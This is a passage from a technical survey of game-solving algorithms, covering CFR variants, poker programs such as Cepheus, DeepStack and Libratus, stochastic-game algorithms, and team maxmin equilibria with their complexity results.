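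Linear CFR did worse than CFR+ in Goofspiel and over long runs. Discounted CFR is a compromise between the two. In every round it shrinks old positive regrets slightly and halves negative ones, and it weights round t by t² in the average strategy. It matched or beat CFR+ in every game that Brown and Sandholm tested, and on parts of no-limit hold'em it usually won by a factor of two or three. Linear weighting also speeds up sampled CFR, but the changes in CFR+ do not.

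Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2020) introduced predictive CFR+ in *Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability*. It uses the forecast from optimistic Hedge, so each learner adds the last round's regrets to its totals a second time before choosing a mixture. On 18 benchmark games, it converged faster, sometimes by a factor of 100 or more, than all earlier variants except on two poker games. Discounted CFR remained the fastest on all but the shallowest poker games.

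### Worst-case rates and observed speed

Methods with a guaranteed rate of 1/T, such as mirror prox, existed before CFR. The CFR family usually beats them on large game trees, even though CFR's guarantee is only 1/√T. According to *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025), regret matching, with or without the floor at zero, is no faster than 1/√T on some games, so the slower guarantee is not just a weakness of the proof.

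One likely reason CFR is fast in practice is that regret matching has no learning rate. Counterfactual values are weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent lead to an information set, so their scale varies enormously across the game tree. A method such as Hedge would need a different learning rate at each information set. Regret matching depends only on the ratios between regrets, so multiplying all payoffs by a positive constant doesn't change the strategy it produces.

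Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025), in *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence*, trace the slow cases of the predictive version to the norm of the regret vector, which acts like the inverse of a learning rate. When the norm shrinks, the player's strategy starts to change abruptly and the opponent's predictions fail, even in a 3-by-3 game. Their variant shifts the predicted regrets so that the norm never falls, and it converges at a rate of 1/T in every matrix game. For game trees, their proof requires an equilibrium in which both players' own moves give every information set a positive weight, and the constant can be very large if some of those weights are tiny.

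Their experiments also support the explanation based on scale. Ordinary gradient steps had lagged behind regret matching on large games, but they performed about as well once the learning rate adapted to past forecast errors.

Practitioners update the players in turn because it works, but most proofs assume simultaneous updates. In *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) proved a 1/T rate in matrix games for alternating updates when the learner adds only half of the last round's regrets as its forecast. Its current strategies also converge to a single equilibrium. With simultaneous updates, the gap of the same learner's current strategies never stays below 0.57 on one 4-by-4 game, so the order of updates can determine whether they converge.

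One half is the only fixed fraction for which their key inequality holds on every sequence of payoffs. With a third instead, the gap of the average on one very large matrix game fell only like 1/√T over a billion rounds. Nobody has a general convergence proof for the full forecast with alternating updates, even in matrix games. That version is nonetheless the solver in Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board.

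Nguyen and colleagues also compared the methods by exact exploitability on 15 game trees, including poker, Goofspiel and Battleship, recording how long each took to reach targets of 10⁻³, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹. Half prediction needed fewer rounds than predictive CFR+ in 20 of 33 comparisons, more in 6, and about the same in 7. The current strategies and averages that heavily favoured late rounds were both far less exploitable than the plain average, which most of the theory concerns. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (2026) gives a variant of regret matching whose current strategies have a gap that, in matrix games, eventually shrinks by a roughly constant factor per round. The floor-at-zero method stalls on all three of the paper's published test games, and the predictive version stalls on two.

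### Solving limit hold'em

Before 2015, poker programs simplified the game by abstraction. Zinkevich and colleagues sorted the possible cards into ten groups in each betting round and treated all hands in a group alike. The resulting strategy was 2.2 mbb from equilibrium in the simplified game, where 1 mbb is a thousandth of a big blind (the larger forced opening bet) per hand. In the real game, an opponent could win more than that by exploiting differences between hands in the same group.

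In 2015, Michael Bowling, Neil Burch, Michael Johanson and Oskari Tammelin ran CFR+ on the full game, without abstraction, using 4,800 processor cores for about 68 days. The game has 3.16 × 10¹⁷ states, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Their program, Cepheus, reached an exploitability of 0.986 mbb per hand. They also found that the dealer, who acts last in most betting rounds, has an advantage of about 88 to 90 mbb.

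They called the game "essentially solved" because a lifetime of play is too short to reliably detect the remaining error. A person playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. Results in limit hold'em have a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds per hand, so the lifetime average would have a standard error of 0.64 mbb per hand. Even someone who played the perfect counter-strategy could not be 95% sure of finishing ahead.

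### Subgame solving

In no-limit hold'em a player can bet any amount up to their whole stack. With the usual stacks of 200 big blinds, the two-player game has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, and no computer can store a strategy for it. Programs therefore solve the remaining part of the game, called the subgame, in more detail while they play. Some first compute a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint, and others do without one.

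In chess, a program can analyse the current position and ignore how the players got there. This is unsafe in games with hidden information. Suppose Row secretly picks rock, paper or scissors, and Column then picks without seeing Row's choice. If we treat Column's choice as a subgame and assume that Row mixed evenly, as in equilibrium, every reply earns 0 on average. A solver may therefore return "always rock", but Row can then switch to paper and win every time. The assumption about Row's choice holds only as long as Column's strategy gives Row no reason to change it.

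Burch, Johanson and Bowling published a remedy in 2014. Their solver records how much each possible opponent hand could earn against the blueprint in the subgame, then searches for a strategy that gives no hand more than its recorded amount. To enforce this, it adds a move at the start in which the opponent, knowing its hand, either plays on or takes the recorded amount. In the example, Row's three "hands" are rock, paper and scissors, each worth 0, and only an even mixture holds all three to 0. If the solver meets these limits exactly, the new strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint.

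### DeepStack and Libratus

DeepStack, from a group led by Bowling, was one of two programs that used subgame solving to beat professionals at heads-up no-limit hold'em. At each decision it solved a new subgame that looked only a few moves ahead, instead of relying on a complete blueprint. Neural networks estimated the counterfactual values beyond that point. The group trained these networks on millions of randomly generated poker situations solved with CFR.

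In late 2016, 33 professionals played a total of 44,852 hands against DeepStack. The organizers asked each to play 3,000 hands, and 11 did. DeepStack won 492 mbb per hand overall, more than four standard errors above zero. A second estimate, which removed much of the luck by correcting for the cards, was 486 mbb per hand, more than 20 standard errors above zero. By that estimate, DeepStack beat all 11 players who finished, ten of them by a statistically significant margin.

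Libratus, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, computed a blueprint strategy in advance and solved much smaller subgames during play. According to *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games*, it used sampled CFR for the blueprint, because the game tree was far too large for full passes, and unsampled methods for the subgames. It solved subgames from the third betting round on. When an opponent bet an amount that its simplified game did not contain, it solved a new subgame that included that amount.

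In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four specialists in the two-player game, who shared $200,000 according to their results. The players were paired, and the two in each pair played the same deals from opposite sides, so that luck in the deals largely cancelled out. Libratus won by 147 mbb per hand, with a significance level of 99.98%, and all four players lost.

The two win rates do not show which program was closer to equilibrium, because the opponents, incentives and formats differed. A win rate depends heavily on the opponent's mistakes. One of Zinkevich and colleagues' programs won 106 mbb per hand from one entrant in a 2006 competition and 746 from another, close to the 750 that a player loses by folding every hand. An equilibrium strategy may also win nothing from a terrible player. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, choosing each move with equal probability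 wins nothing on average against someone who always plays rock.

A good record does not show that a strategy is hard to exploit. PsOpti4, half of the program that won the 2006 competition, lost at most 55 mbb per hand in matches run by Zinkevich and colleagues, who also computed a strategy that beat it by 175. The gap can be much wider in no-limit poker. Viliam Lisý and Bowling built a simple opponent that tracks which hands a program could hold and assumes that no one will bet again. It won more than 3,000 mbb per hand from strong competition programs, four times what they would have lost by always folding.

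The same opponent lost to DeepStack, which is some evidence in DeepStack's favour, but such tests give only a lower bound on exploitability. Nobody has computed the exact exploitability of DeepStack or Libratus, because that would require searching the full game for a best response.

### Neural networks instead of tables

Hand-made abstractions can erase important differences. D'Orazio, Morrill and Wright (2019), in *Bounds for Approximate Regret-Matching Algorithms*, present function approximation as a natural alternative, in which a trained function generalizes across similar information sets. Brown, Adam Lerer and colleagues introduced Deep CFR in 2019. It samples the game tree as Lanctot and colleagues do and trains one network to predict regrets and a second to learn the average strategy from stored samples. Neural fictitious self-play, introduced by Johannes Heinrich and David Silver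 in 2016, trains one network to find a best response and another to imitate past best responses.

Other methods aim to make the current strategy converge, so that one network is enough. DeepNash, which DeepMind published in 2022 for the board game Stratego, penalizes moving away from a reference strategy, the remedy described earlier for matrix games. Stratego has about 10⁵³⁵ possible games. DeepNash won 84% of its ranked matches against expert players on an online platform but, as with the poker results, this gives little information about its exploitability.

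Exact comparisons need games small enough for a complete best-response calculation. In 2025, Max Rudolph, Nathan Lichtlé and colleagues wrote fast software for this calculation and used it on games such as phantom tic-tac-toe, in which players cannot see each other's moves. Across thousands of training runs, the methods built on fictitious play, CFR and repeated best responses did not outperform generic policy-gradient methods, which make actions that turned out well more likely and add a bonus for randomness.

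This was surprising because researchers had developed the specialized methods believing that plain self-play would cycle without converging. The bonus for randomness seems to serve the same purpose as the penalty in DeepNash. Even these games are much smaller than no-limit hold'em, and the ranking could change in games where no one can compute a best response. For game trees that fit in memory, the tabular CFR variants remain the standard choice, since they reach exploitabilities of 10⁻⁹ in some games. They also work on the two-player games that researchers later constructed from team games.

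## Zero-sum games played over many states, from 1953 to 2026

A finite game tree describes a game that ends after a limited number of moves. If play can keep returning to the same position, the tree is infinite. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley instead described such games with a finite set of states, each with its own payoff matrix.

Row and Column both know the current state and pick actions at the same time. Their actions determine a payoff to Row and the probabilities of the next state. Each round counts γ times as much as the one before, where the discount factor γ is below 1. This has the same effect as a chance of 1 − γ that the game ends after each round. Shapley proved that every state has a value and that both players have optimal stationary strategies, which use the same mixture on every visit to a given state.

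### Value iteration

Suppose we have an estimate v(s) of the value of every state s. We can add to each payoff in the matrix of s what these estimates predict for the rest of the game:

r(s, a, b) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) · v(s′)

Here r is the immediate payoff and P gives the probabilities of the next state s′. The result is an ordinary matrix game, and its value is the new estimate for s. Let T be the map that updates all states at once. The true values are the only list that T leaves unchanged. (The update relies on every matrix game having a single value, which fails when teams whose members randomize separately replace the players.)

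T is a contraction, so it brings any two lists of estimates closer together. If the lists differ by at most δ in every state, the entries of the two matrices for a state differ by at most γδ. The expected payoffs of any pair of strategies in the two matrices then also differ by at most γδ, and so do the values of the two matrices. Each step therefore multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

For example, take a game with two states, open and closed, and γ = 1/2. In the open state, Row and Column each pick 0 or 1, and Row wins 1 if the picks agree. The game stays open only if both pick 1. Once the game closes, it pays nothing. If v is the estimate for the open state, the matrix is [[1, 0], [0, 1 + v/2]], and the formula for 2-by-2 games gives the new estimate (1 + v/2)/(2 + v/2). The true value satisfies v² + 3v − 2 = 0, so it is (√17 − 3)/2, or about 0.56155.

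| Step | Estimate | Error | Largest error that γ = 1/2 allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.56155 | 0.56155 |
| 1 | 0.50000 | 0.06155 | 0.28078 |
| 2 | 0.55556 | 0.00600 | 0.14039 |
| 3 | 0.56098 | 0.00058 | 0.07019 |
| 4 | 0.56150 | 0.00006 | 0.03510 |

The error shrinks about tenfold per step. The players both pick 1 in the same round only 19% of the time, so only that share of the error carries over to the next estimate, and the discount halves it.

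In other games, value iteration converges no faster than the guarantee. If a game has a single state and the payoff is 1 every round, each step multiplies the error by exactly γ. With γ = 0.999999, halving the error takes about 693,000 steps, and each further 9 adds one digit to the input but multiplies the number of steps by about ten. Value iteration is therefore efficient for a fixed discount factor but can take exponential time when the discount factor is part of the input.

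### Games in which one player moves at a time

The value in the example is irrational, although all the payoffs are whole numbers. This cannot happen if only one player, or chance, acts in each state, because T then only takes maxima, minima and averages, and neither player needs to randomize.

In a mean-payoff game, two players move a token along the arrows of a finite graph forever. Each position belongs to Max or Min, who chooses the next arrow from there. Every arrow has a weight, and Min pays Max the long-run average of the weights. A parity game has whole-number priorities on its positions instead of weights, and Max wins if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. In a simple stochastic game, a fair coin flip chooses the next arrow at some positions, and Max tries to reach a position called Win.

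A parity game with n positions becomes a mean-payoff game if every arrow out of a position with priority p gets weight (−n)ᵖ. On any cycle that visits no position twice, the highest priority then outweighs all lower ones together. Mean-payoff games are a special case of stochastic mean-payoff games, which also have chance positions. *Reducing Stochastic Games to Semidefinite Programming*, by Bodirsky, Loho and Skomra, describes a 2009 reduction by Daniel Andersson and Peter Bro Miltersen from stochastic mean-payoff games to simple stochastic games. A fast algorithm for simple stochastic games would therefore give fast algorithms for the other three.

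In all these games, both players have optimal positional strategies, which always choose the same arrow from a given position. Anne Condon used this in 1992 to show that deciding whether a simple stochastic game has value at least 1/2 is in both NP and coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short, checkable proofs. Max's optimal strategy proves a "yes" answer. Once it is fixed, only Min has choices left, and a linear program finds Min's best reply in polynomial time. Min's optimal strategy proves a "no" answer in the same way. As with Nash equilibria, this makes NP-completeness very unlikely, yet for decades nobody found a polynomial-time algorithm.

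One player's optimal strategy in a mean-payoff game is enough to compute the values, but it may not help find the other player's optimal strategy. Dorfman and Zwick (2026) proved this in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* by slightly changing a game in which every position has value 0. They add an exit worth 0 at each of Min's positions. Always exiting is then optimal for Min, and knowing this gives no information about the original game, but any optimal strategy for Max in the new game is also optimal in the original. They also showed that finding optimal strategies when all values are 0 is as hard, up to polynomial factors, as solving any mean-payoff game.

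### Strategy iteration

Strategy iteration improves a strategy directly, starting with any positional strategy for Max. It computes Min's best reply and the resulting values, then switches Max's choice wherever another move would be better under those values. It repeats these steps until no switch helps.

Suppose Max owns position a, Min owns position b, and γ = 1/2. Max can stay at a for a payoff of 1 or move to b for 0. Min can stay at b, paying 6, or return to a, paying 5. If Max always stays, a is worth 2. Min's best reply at b is to return, so b is worth 5 + 2/2 = 6. Moving from a to b would then earn 6/2 = 3, which is more than 2, so Max switches. Under the new strategy, a is worth 10/3 and b is worth 20/3. Staying for one round would now earn 1 + 5/3 = 8/3, which is less than 10/3, so the strategy is optimal.

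A switch never lowers the value that Max guarantees from any position, and it raises the value from at least one. No strategy can therefore repeat, so the process must end. Thomas Hansen, Miltersen and Uri Zwick proved in 2013 that it takes strongly polynomial time if the discount factor is fixed.

When the discount factor is part of the input, strategy iteration can take exponentially many rounds even with a single player. In practice it is fast, and *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo, 2026) gives one explanation. In its model, an adversary chooses the graph and the rewards, and a little random noise is then added to each reward. A variant of strategy iteration then takes polynomial time on average, so the slow cases depend on precisely chosen rewards. The result covers only games without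 chance positions. In games that have them, strategy iteration can need more than polynomial time even after such noise.

Walter Ludwig found a faster randomized method in 1995. Suppose Max has two choices at each of n positions. The algorithm picks one of these positions at random, fixes Max's current choice there, and solves the remaining game recursively. If changing the fixed choice would then help, the algorithm changes it and continues from the improved strategy.

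A switch often settles more than one position. Rank the n positions by the best result that Max could get while keeping the current choice there. If the algorithm picked the position ranked i-th from the bottom, the improved strategy beats everything possible with the current choice at any of the lowest i positions. Max will never return to those choices, so only n − i positions remain undecided. All ranks are equally likely, so the expected number of switches satisfies

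S(n) ≤ S(n − 1) + 1 + (1/n) · (S(0) + S(1) + … + S(n − 1))

This grows roughly like e^(2√n). For n = 100 that is about 5 × 10⁸, compared with 10³⁰ strategies. The bound is subexponential because the exponent grows more slowly than n. Halman's *Strongly subexponential algorithms for Simple Stochastic Games, Parity Games, Mean Payoff Games* extended such bounds to positions with any number of choices by showing that simple stochastic games fit a general framework that also covers linear programs.

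### From quasipolynomial to polynomial time

In 2017 Cristian Calude, Sanjay Jain and colleagues solved parity games with n positions and d priorities in quasipolynomial time, about n^(log d). Their algorithm keeps a short summary of the play so far, with evidence for chains of positions in which the highest priority between consecutive members is always even. Once a chain has more than n members, some position must appear twice, and the loop between its two appearances has an even highest priority. Chain lengths double from one entry of the summary to the next, so about log n entries are enough. There are therefore about d^(log n) = n^(log d) possible summaries.

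These techniques did not carry over to mean-payoff games. The first quasipolynomial algorithms for those games appeared in a collection of preprints that OpenAI released in October 2026. According to the catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an unreleased internal model produced the preprints, and OpenAI formalized part of the collection in Lean. The algorithm for stochastic mean-payoff games finds the positions of non-negative value in about L^(c·log L) steps, where L is the input length in bits and c is a constant.

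A second approach began from the contraction T. Xi Chen, Yuhao Li and Mihalis Yannakakis showed in 2024 that a polynomial number of evaluations is enough to approximate a contraction's fixed point, but their algorithm took exponential time to choose where to evaluate. Combining it with a method for splitting the problem later gave the first deterministic subexponential algorithm for simple stochastic and mean-payoff games, as Chen, Li and Yannakakis (2026) recount in *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points*.

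In October, Soleymani and Farina (2026) reached quasipolynomial time in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*. Their algorithm keeps a box that contains the point the contraction leaves unchanged, and repeatedly shortens every side by an eighth. To choose which end of a side to cut, it needs a test that is right whenever the point lies close to one of the two ends. It first solves two problems with half as many coordinates to build weak tests, which are reliable only when the point is extremely close to an end. It then combines many weak tests by majority vote, as the machine-learning method AdaBoost does. Unlike OpenAI's October algorithms, this one works for any contraction, including those that don't come from games.

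On November 28, Kalai reported a polynomial-time algorithm that finds the optimal strategy in stochastic zero-sum games with perfect information, a class that covers all the games in which one player moves at a time.

Combining published results also shows that such an algorithm exists. The extremal-price search described earlier finds the list that a contraction leaves unchanged, and a theorem of Lu and colleagues bounds its running time. If the contraction acts on lists of d numbers between −1 and 1 and multiplies differences by at most 1 − 2^(−b), the search gets within 2^(−q) of the unchanged list in time polynomial in d, q and b. Value iteration might need about 2ᵇ steps to get that close.

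A simple stochastic game with n positions can be solved by first adding a 2^(−b) chance of losing to every move. The map T then meets the condition, and choosing b proportional to n keeps the change in the values negligible. The exact values are fractions with denominators of at most 4ⁿ, so two different values are at least 1/16ⁿ apart. Approximating them to a number of digits proportional to n is therefore enough to identify them exactly. Andersson and Miltersen's reductions extend the result to stochastic mean-payoff games.

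This route takes more steps when the numbers in the input are longer. Lu and colleagues removed this dependence on length for games with a fixed number k of chance positions. When there are no chance positions, their algorithm keeps one strategy for each player and computes what each strategy guarantees. In every round, one price search improves both strategies and at least halves the largest gap between the two guarantees. The possible gaps fall into a polynomial number of narrow ranges, however long the input numbers are, so the number of rounds is polynomial.

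The algorithm replaces a chance position with a final payoff of unknown size x and runs the solver for the simpler game with x left as a symbol. Each time the solver has to compare two numbers that involve x, it needs one extra run of the same solver. Each chance position therefore roughly squares the work, and the total is N^(O(2ᵏ)) operations, where N is the size of the graph and k is the number of chance positions. For k = 0, this gives a strongly polynomial algorithm for mean-payoff games.

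### What remains for simultaneous moves

The same theorem applies to Shapley's original games. T is still a contraction and can be evaluated by linear programming, so an algorithm can approximate the values of a discounted game in time polynomial in the input length and the number of digits required.

Games without a discount are harder. In the Big Match, which David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson analysed in 1968, Column picks 0 or 1 every day and Row tries to guess the pick, winning 1 when right. The first time Row guesses 1, that day's payoff repeats forever. The value is an average of 1/2 per day, but no stationary strategy guarantees Row more than 0. If Row never guesses 1, Column can always pick 1, and Row never wins. If Row guesses 1 with some fixed positive probability each day, Column can always pick 0, and Row will eventually lock in a payoff of 0. To do better, Row must respond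 to Column's past picks.

Stationary strategies come close to optimal when Row only has to reach a target state, but they may need probabilities that are doubly exponentially small in the size of the game. Such a number has exponentially many digits, so a player's strategy may be too long to serve as the proof that Condon's argument requires. Discounting does not avoid the problem, because the discount factor may have to be doubly exponentially close to 1, which makes the number b in Lu and colleagues' theorem exponential.

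Asadi and Chatterjee (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, nevertheless showed that approximate values have short proofs checkable in polynomial time. Deciding whether the value is clearly above or clearly below a threshold is therefore in both NP and coNP, as in Condon's theorem. Their lower bound is that approximation is at least as hard as solving simple stochastic games. Those games now have a polynomial-time algorithm, so this bound is no longer evidence that approximation is hard, but no polynomial-time algorithm for approximation is known.

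Deciding whether the exact value reaches a threshold appears to be harder. Asadi and Chatterjee proved that it is at least as hard as PosSLP, the problem of deciding whether a short sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications produces a positive number. That number can have exponentially many digits, and no polynomial-time algorithm for PosSLP is known. They also proved an upper bound by showing that "yes" and "no" answers can each be expressed as the existence of a real solution to a system of polynomial equations and inequalities.

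## Teams that cannot coordinate: the team maxmin equilibrium, from 1997

The methods so far all rely on a game having a single value that both sides can secure. When teammates must randomize separately, the game may have no such value, even against a single opponent.

Suppose a team of k members plays against one adversary, and all players move simultaneously. The team members may agree beforehand on a mixed strategy for each of them, but during play each member draws an action independently. *Converging to Team-Maxmin Equilibria in Zero-Sum Multiplayer Games* (Zhang and An, 2020) gives the example of New York police officers, who work independently of officers in other sectors except in precinct-wide emergencies.

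Write x = (x₁, …, xₖ) for the members' strategies, y for the adversary's, and u(x, y) for the team's expected payoff. The members' best guarantee is

v = max over x of min over y of u(x, y)

where x ranges only over combinations of independent mixed strategies. A combination that achieves v is a team maxmin profile. Von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, defined a team maxmin equilibrium (TME) as a Nash equilibrium in which the team plays such a profile.

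### The matching game worked out

In the matching game, let the two members pick 0 with probabilities p and q. The team earns pq if the adversary picks 0 and (1 − p)(1 − q) if the adversary picks 1. The product of these two payoffs is p(1 − p) · q(1 − q), which is at most 1/4 · 1/4 = 1/16, so the smaller payoff is at most 1/4. Both payoffs equal 1/4 when p = q = 1/2, so v = 1/4.

Team members who play an arbitrary Nash equilibrium can lose all of this, because their payoff is 0 in the equilibrium where both pick 0 and the adversary picks 1.

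Suppose instead that the adversary announces a mixed strategy first, picking 0 with probability z. Both members can then pick whichever number is more likely, which earns them the larger of z and 1 − z. The adversary does best with z = 1/2, which gives the team 1/2. The team's payoff is 1/4 if it commits first and 1/2 if the adversary does, so the minimax theorem does not hold here.

The geometric proof of that theorem shows where it breaks down. List the team's payoffs against 0 and against 1 as a pair. The members can reach (1, 0) by both picking 0 and (0, 1) by both picking 1, but they cannot reach the midpoint (1/2, 1/2), because independent draws often disagree. The set of reachable pairs is not convex, so a hyperplane need not separate it from the pairs the team would like to reach. (A joint plan drawn in advance would fill in the missing points and guarantee 1/2.)

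For this reason, Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, suggests using the word "equilibrium" with care here. The advantage of committing last can be even larger when both sides are teams. Schulman and Vazirani, in *The Duality Gap for Two-Team Zero-Sum Games*, found that this advantage can reach 2(1 − 2^(1−k)) with k players on each side, two actions per player and payoffs between −1 and 1. This is 0 for single players, 1 for pairs, and close to the maximum of 2 for large teams.

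### Every maxmin profile extends to an equilibrium

A team maxmin profile protects the team against the adversary. Von Stengel and Koller proved that, for any such profile, the adversary has a strategy y against which no team member gains by switching alone. Their proof uses linear programming duality, but the version below uses the minimax theorem for matrix games.

Any team maxmin profile x defines an auxiliary matrix game. Row chooses a team member i and one of that member's actions, and Column chooses an adversary action b. The payoff is what the team earns if member i takes the chosen action, the other members follow x, and the adversary plays b. This game has only two players, so it has a value w.

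Row can guarantee v by naming any member i and drawing the action from xᵢ, so w is at least v. Suppose that w were larger. Row would then have a strategy that names member i with probability pᵢ, draws the action from some mixture zᵢ, and earns at least w against every b. In the original game, let each member i independently use zᵢ instead of xᵢ with the small probability εpᵢ. About 1 − ε of the time nobody switches, about ε of the time exactly one member does, and the chance that two or more do is of order ε². For some constant C, the team's payoff against every b is then at least

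(1 − ε)v + εw − Cε²

For small ε this exceeds v, which contradicts the choice of v as the best guarantee. Therefore w = v.

Let y be Column's optimal strategy in the auxiliary game. Against y, the team earns exactly v by following x, and no member can raise this by switching alone. The adversary cannot push the team below v, because x guarantees v. So x and y form a Nash equilibrium.

No Nash equilibrium gives the team more than v, because the adversary plays a best response in any equilibrium and the team therefore gets exactly what its own strategies guarantee. Conversely, any equilibrium that gives the team v must contain a team maxmin profile. The TMEs are therefore exactly the team's best Nash equilibria. Except for special payoffs there is only one, so team members don't have to guess which equilibrium their partners have in mind.

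The proof also gives a way to compute y. Once x is known, a linear program solves the auxiliary game, and it is small because the game has one row for each action of each member. Not every best response to x works as y. In the matching game, 0 and 1 are both best responses for the adversary when both members mix evenly, but if the adversary always picked 0, either member could raise the team's payoff from 1/4 to 1/2 by also always picking 0. Only an even mixture by the adversary removes this incentive. It protects the adversary only against one member switching at a time, since the team would still earn 1/2 if both members switched to 0.

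Iimura's *On the team-maxmin equilibria* (2024) extends the theorem to games with infinitely many actions, under continuity and concavity conditions. Like the original proof, Iimura's does not use a fixed-point theorem, so it shows that these games have equilibria without relying on Nash's result.

### Why the best profile is hard to find

If all members but one fix their strategies, the remaining member faces an ordinary matrix game against the adversary. Choosing all the strategies together is harder because the team's expected payoff depends on products of the members' probabilities.

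A two-player matrix game with whole-number payoffs always has a rational value, but a team game may not. Suppose that in the matching game the team wins 2 instead of 1 when all three players pick 1. The members do best when each picks 0 with probability p, where p² = 2(1 − p)². This gives p = 2 − √2, or about 0.586, and a guarantee of 6 − 4√2, or about 0.343. Both numbers are irrational. Hansen, Hansen and colleagues introduced this example in *Approximability and Parameterized Complexity of Minmax Values* (2008), and a later paper corrected a flaw in their proof.

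The first hardness proof came from the study of repeated games, in which players can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish anyone who cheats. The harshest credible threat holds the cheat to the lowest payoff the others can enforce. With three players, the two punishers are in effect a team against the cheat. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007) proved in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* that computing this payoff is NP-hard.

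The reduction starts from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether the nodes of a graph can be coloured with three colours so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour. Given a graph with n nodes, each of the two team members names a node and a colour for it. Their answers clash if they give one node two colours or give the same colour to two nodes joined by an edge. The adversary names one of the members and guesses which node that member chose. The adversary wins 1 if the guess is right or the answers clash, and 0 otherwise.

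If the graph has a valid colouring, the members can agree on one. Each then draws a node at random and names its agreed colour. Their answers never clash, so the adversary wins only by guessing the node, with probability 1/n.

If the graph has no valid colouring, the adversary can always win with probability at least 1/n + 1/(3n²). If some member names some node at least that often, the adversary can achieve this by guessing that node. Otherwise, both members spread their choices almost evenly, and each names every node with probability at least 2/(3n). The adversary can then guess a node uniformly at random, which is right with probability 1/n whatever the members do.

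To bound the probability of a clash, suppose we draw a colour for every node from each member's strategy, giving two complete colourings. If the colourings differ at some node, the members clash there. If they are identical, some edge joins two nodes of the same colour, because no valid colouring exists. Every draw therefore contains at least one clashing pair of nodes. The members name any particular pair with probability at least 4/(9n²), so they clash with at least that probability. The adversary's total is at least 1/n + (1 − 1/n) · 4/(9n²), which is at least 1/n + 1/(3n²) when n is 4 or more.

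Each member has m = 3n actions, so the two cases differ by 3/m². Finding strategies whose guarantee is less than 3/m² below the team's best is therefore NP-hard, even with two members and payoffs of 0 and 1.

Hansen and colleagues strengthened this by replacing every action with many identical copies. The copies leave the value unchanged but make m larger, so the same error, written as 1/m^δ, has a smaller δ. With enough copies, the problem is NP-hard for an error of 1/m^δ, for any fixed δ > 0.

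Computing exact answers may be even harder. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) lists a 2019 result on deciding whether two players can hold a third to a payoff of at most 0. This problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, and the class of problems that reduce to the latter contains NP.

These results do not cover constant errors such as 0.01. NP-hardness is unlikely for such errors, because Hansen and colleagues found a quasipolynomial-time algorithm for them. In *Approximating the minmax value of 3-player games within a constant*, Eickmeyer, Hansen and Verbin (2012) gave different evidence that polynomial time is not enough, based on the planted clique problem. The problem is to tell a random graph from one in which somebody has also joined all the nodes of some group to one another. If this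 problem is hard, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the value of every three-player game with payoffs of 0 and 1 to within a constant below about 0.19.

### Searching through simple strategies

The quasipolynomial algorithm rests on a 1994 theorem of Richard Lipton and Neal Young. In a matrix game with m actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1, a player can come within ε of the value by choosing uniformly from a list of about ln m/(2ε²) actions, possibly with repeats. If the player draws this list at random from an optimal strategy, then by Hoeffding's inequality the chance that it does more than ε worse than that strategy against any one adversary action is at most about 1/m. There are only m adversary actions, so some list does at most ε worse against all of them.

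The theorem applies to a team one member at a time. If the second member's optimal strategy is fixed, the first member plays a matrix game and can switch to a short list while losing at most ε. The second member can then do the same. So an algorithm can try every pair of short lists, compute what each pair guarantees, and keep the best. For a constant error, this takes about m^(log m) steps.

With ten actions each and an error of 0.1 per member, a list has 116 entries, and there are still about 2 × 10²⁶ pairs. Lists of constant length would make the search polynomial, but Hansen and colleagues showed that they are not always enough. In their counterexample, the adversary names a small set of actions for each member and wins if both members choose from the sets named for them. Members who mix over all their actions almost always win, but if each uses only a few, the adversary can name those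 actions and win every time.

The search is easier when the adversary has few actions. If the adversary has d actions, each team member needs to use at most d actions, by Shapley and Snow's result on matrix games. An algorithm can try every choice of d actions per member and solve each resulting small game as a system of polynomial inequalities. This takes polynomial time for a fixed d, but the exponent of m grows with d.

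Hansen and colleagues also gave evidence that this growth is unavoidable. They reduced the problem of finding d mutually connected nodes in a graph to approximating the value of a game with 2d adversary actions, so an algorithm whose exponent grew more slowly than d would also speed up that search. They concluded that no algorithm is likely to keep its exponent constant as d grows.

### Algorithms on random games

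Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2017), in *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, ran the first experiments. They compared the search through short lists with three other methods.

The most direct method gives the whole problem to BARON, a global optimizer. It maximizes v under the constraint that the team earns at least v against every adversary action. Each constraint multiplies the members' probabilities together, so a local method could get stuck. A global optimizer avoids this by also maintaining an upper bound on v, which shows how far the best solution so far might be from optimal.

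Another method uses a linear program to find the best joint plan for members who can correlate their actions, then converts that plan into independent strategies. The first member plays each action with the same probability as in the plan, and every other member mixes evenly over the actions the plan uses for them. If the plan plays a joint action with probability P, the independent strategies play it with probability at least P/m^(k−1). With payoffs between 0 and 1, the team therefore keeps at least 1/m^(k−1) of the plan's guarantee. No method can guarantee a larger fraction in general, because in a matching game with m numbers a joint plan earns 1/m, while independent members earn only 1/mᵏ.

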